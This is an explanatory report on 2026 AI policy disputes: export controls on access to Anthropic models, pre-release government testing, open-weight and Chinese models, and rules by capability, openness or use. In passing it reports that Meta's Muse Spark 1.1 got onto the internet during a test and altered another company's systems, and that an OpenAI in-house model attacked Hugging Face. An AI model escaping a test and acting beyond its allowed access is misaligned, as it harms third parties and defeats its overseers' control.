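On 26 June the government allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that there were more than 100 of them. Four days later Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and it restored Fable 5 worldwide.

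### Whether using a model is an export

The order's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department had long treated similar cloud software as a service outside export law. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department didn't already have that power.

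The government could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by distilling its answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unpersuasive. People can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the finished software, but giving the finished software to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export. Lawfare suggested that some answers might themselves be controlled technology, such as those that help someone carry out a cyberattack. That might justify controlling those answers, but it is a weaker reason to block every foreign user. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

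Whether or not the order was legal, it worked because Anthropic held the only authorised copies of both models. A similar order could not have worked for GLM-5.3 after Z.ai published the weights, even if Z.ai had been an American company and obeyed immediately.

The same power hurts legitimate users. People who were using Fable 5 to repair software lost access to it along with any attackers. Whether this power makes closed models safer depends on how well the government uses it. In this case, the government took two weeks to start separating trusted users from the rest.

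### Testing before release, and the exclusion of open models

After the dispute, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future models before release. It also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of weaknesses in a model's safeguards. Mayer Brown reports that another developer had already shown the government its new models and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners.

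According to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), the government's review appears to leave out open models, partly because of lobbying by Nvidia and a group representing small technology companies. Meta's case shows why the exclusion is hard to justify. Its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a test and altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should exempt it from the testing applied to closed models.

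Testers can examine an open model without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This helps answer the common objection that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can remove a closed model's safeguards too, for example by fine-tuning, but this reply is weaker because it understates how much more control a closed provider has.

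### Where export controls can still work

American export rules generally don't cover what anyone can already obtain. Harvard Law Review cites an exception for widely distributed software. The Biden administration followed the same logic in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced models. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule exempted open models and closed models less powerful than the best open ones. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025 without enforcing it.

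Controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints, according to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. There are several candidates:

- A government can restrict sales of the data-centre chips that people need to run the largest models and train their successors. This does nothing about models that run on a laptop, and smugglers have taken Nvidia chips to China.
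- It can require cloud companies to check who rents their chips, or forbid them to offer a particular model. Attackers could rent from companies in other countries.
- It can order hosting sites within its jurisdiction to remove a model. Copies on other sites and private computers remain.
- It can control a model that a domestic company has not yet published. This protects the weights most completely, but has no effect on foreign developers.

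MacCarthy wants to ban open models that fail safety tests and to enforce the ban through hosting sites and cloud companies. The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, objects that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only legitimate users. MacCarthy answers that governments also ban child abuse images even though they can't delete every copy, and that driving a model underground makes it less attractive.

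The size of the model affects which of them is right. If an attacker needs eight data-centre chips, checks by cloud companies could prevent some attacks. A ban on a model that needs 16 gigabytes of memory would mainly deter people who follow the law or don't know where to find the model.

Some opponents of export controls also want a role for the companies that provide access to models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) calls for abandoning controls that fail to achieve their aims, but argues that these companies are often well placed to deal with misuse. They could act against individual customers, so a government would not have to ban the model for everyone.

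### The dispute over Chinese open models

American officials have considered using some of these chokepoints against Chinese open models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes options that Axios reported in July. The Commerce Department had examined adding several Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List, which would effectively stop Americans from using their technology without a licence. Officials also considered restricting government purchases and issuing cybersecurity warnings. Lawfare mentions another proposal, which would make companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

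By November, the government had imposed no such restriction. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), described a milder plan that would require companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Reuters could not establish whether the plan had much support. Legislators in Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026).

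Barring American companies from using Chinese models would do little against misuse, as Amodei argued in July, but it might reduce other risks, such as dependence on Chinese developers or hidden faults in business software. Airbnb says it runs its Chinese models through American providers, which keeps its data separate, but this doesn't remove faults in the weights. Disclosure would let customers ask about such faults, but it would reveal only where a model came from, not how well it had been tested.

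### Rules by capability, by openness and by use

Governments can base duties on what a model is able to do, on whether its weights are public or on what people use it for. Each kind of rule works well for some of the cases in the debate and badly for others:

| Case | Rule by capability | Rule for open models only | Rule by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's in-house model that attacked Hugging Face | Covers it if the rule includes internal use | Misses it | Largely misses it, since no person intended an attack |
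| GLM-5.3 | Covers it, if officials measure abilities and not only computing | Covers it | Applies only once someone misuses it |
| A small image model trained to depict real children | Misses it | Covers it, but the maker will ignore the rule | Covers it |
| Grok's edited photographs of women | May cover the model but miss this harm | Misses it | Covers it |
| An open spelling corrector | Leaves it alone | Burdens it needlessly | Leaves it alone |

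**Rules by capability** cover the models that could do the most damage, whether open or closed. Developers complain about the uncertainty and paperwork. Meta refused to sign the EU Code in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Open-source advocates fear that such rules will make them responsible for copies they don't control, as the first version of SB 1047 would have done. Safety advocates object to relying on companies' own declarations. Computing thresholds are also a weakness, because developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing. Regulators could use the amount of computing to decide which models to look at first and then rely on tests, but they would need staff who can run the tests.

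**Rules that depend on openness** can be stricter or more lenient towards open models. Nvidia, Microsoft and other signatories of the July letter oppose stricter rules for open models. A critic of export controls warned in Just Security that they would require open developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would end open access while doing little about domestic misuse. According to another Just Security article, shutting down American open models would lead the rest of the world to adopt Chinese ones. Safety advocates object to lenient rules, such as the apparent exclusion of open models from the American review. Closed developers can also object that this exclusion favours their competitors.

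Openness is a poor test of whether a model is dangerous, but it affects how much harm a mistake causes. It therefore justifies requiring more evidence before a developer publishes a capable model's weights, but not regulating a harmless model or exempting a dangerous one.

**Rules based on use** suit open-source developers best, because they mostly don't restrict the publication of weights. The AI Act takes this approach to AI systems, but not to the models inside them. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* explains that open-source systems are exempt unless they fall under the rules for high-risk uses, prohibited practices or transparency. Since 2 December 2026, the prohibited practices have included AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual content without the subject's consent.

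Companies that build products object that they may be held responsible for faults in a model they did not train and cannot fully inspect. Open-source developers can have a similar worry if a ban is so broad that it covers a general tool because someone else might abuse it. Safety advocates are mainly concerned about timing. A fine after an offence may deter a business, but it cannot undo an epidemic or recall published weights. Legislators can also be slow to put rules into effect. The EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk uses until December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products until August 2028.
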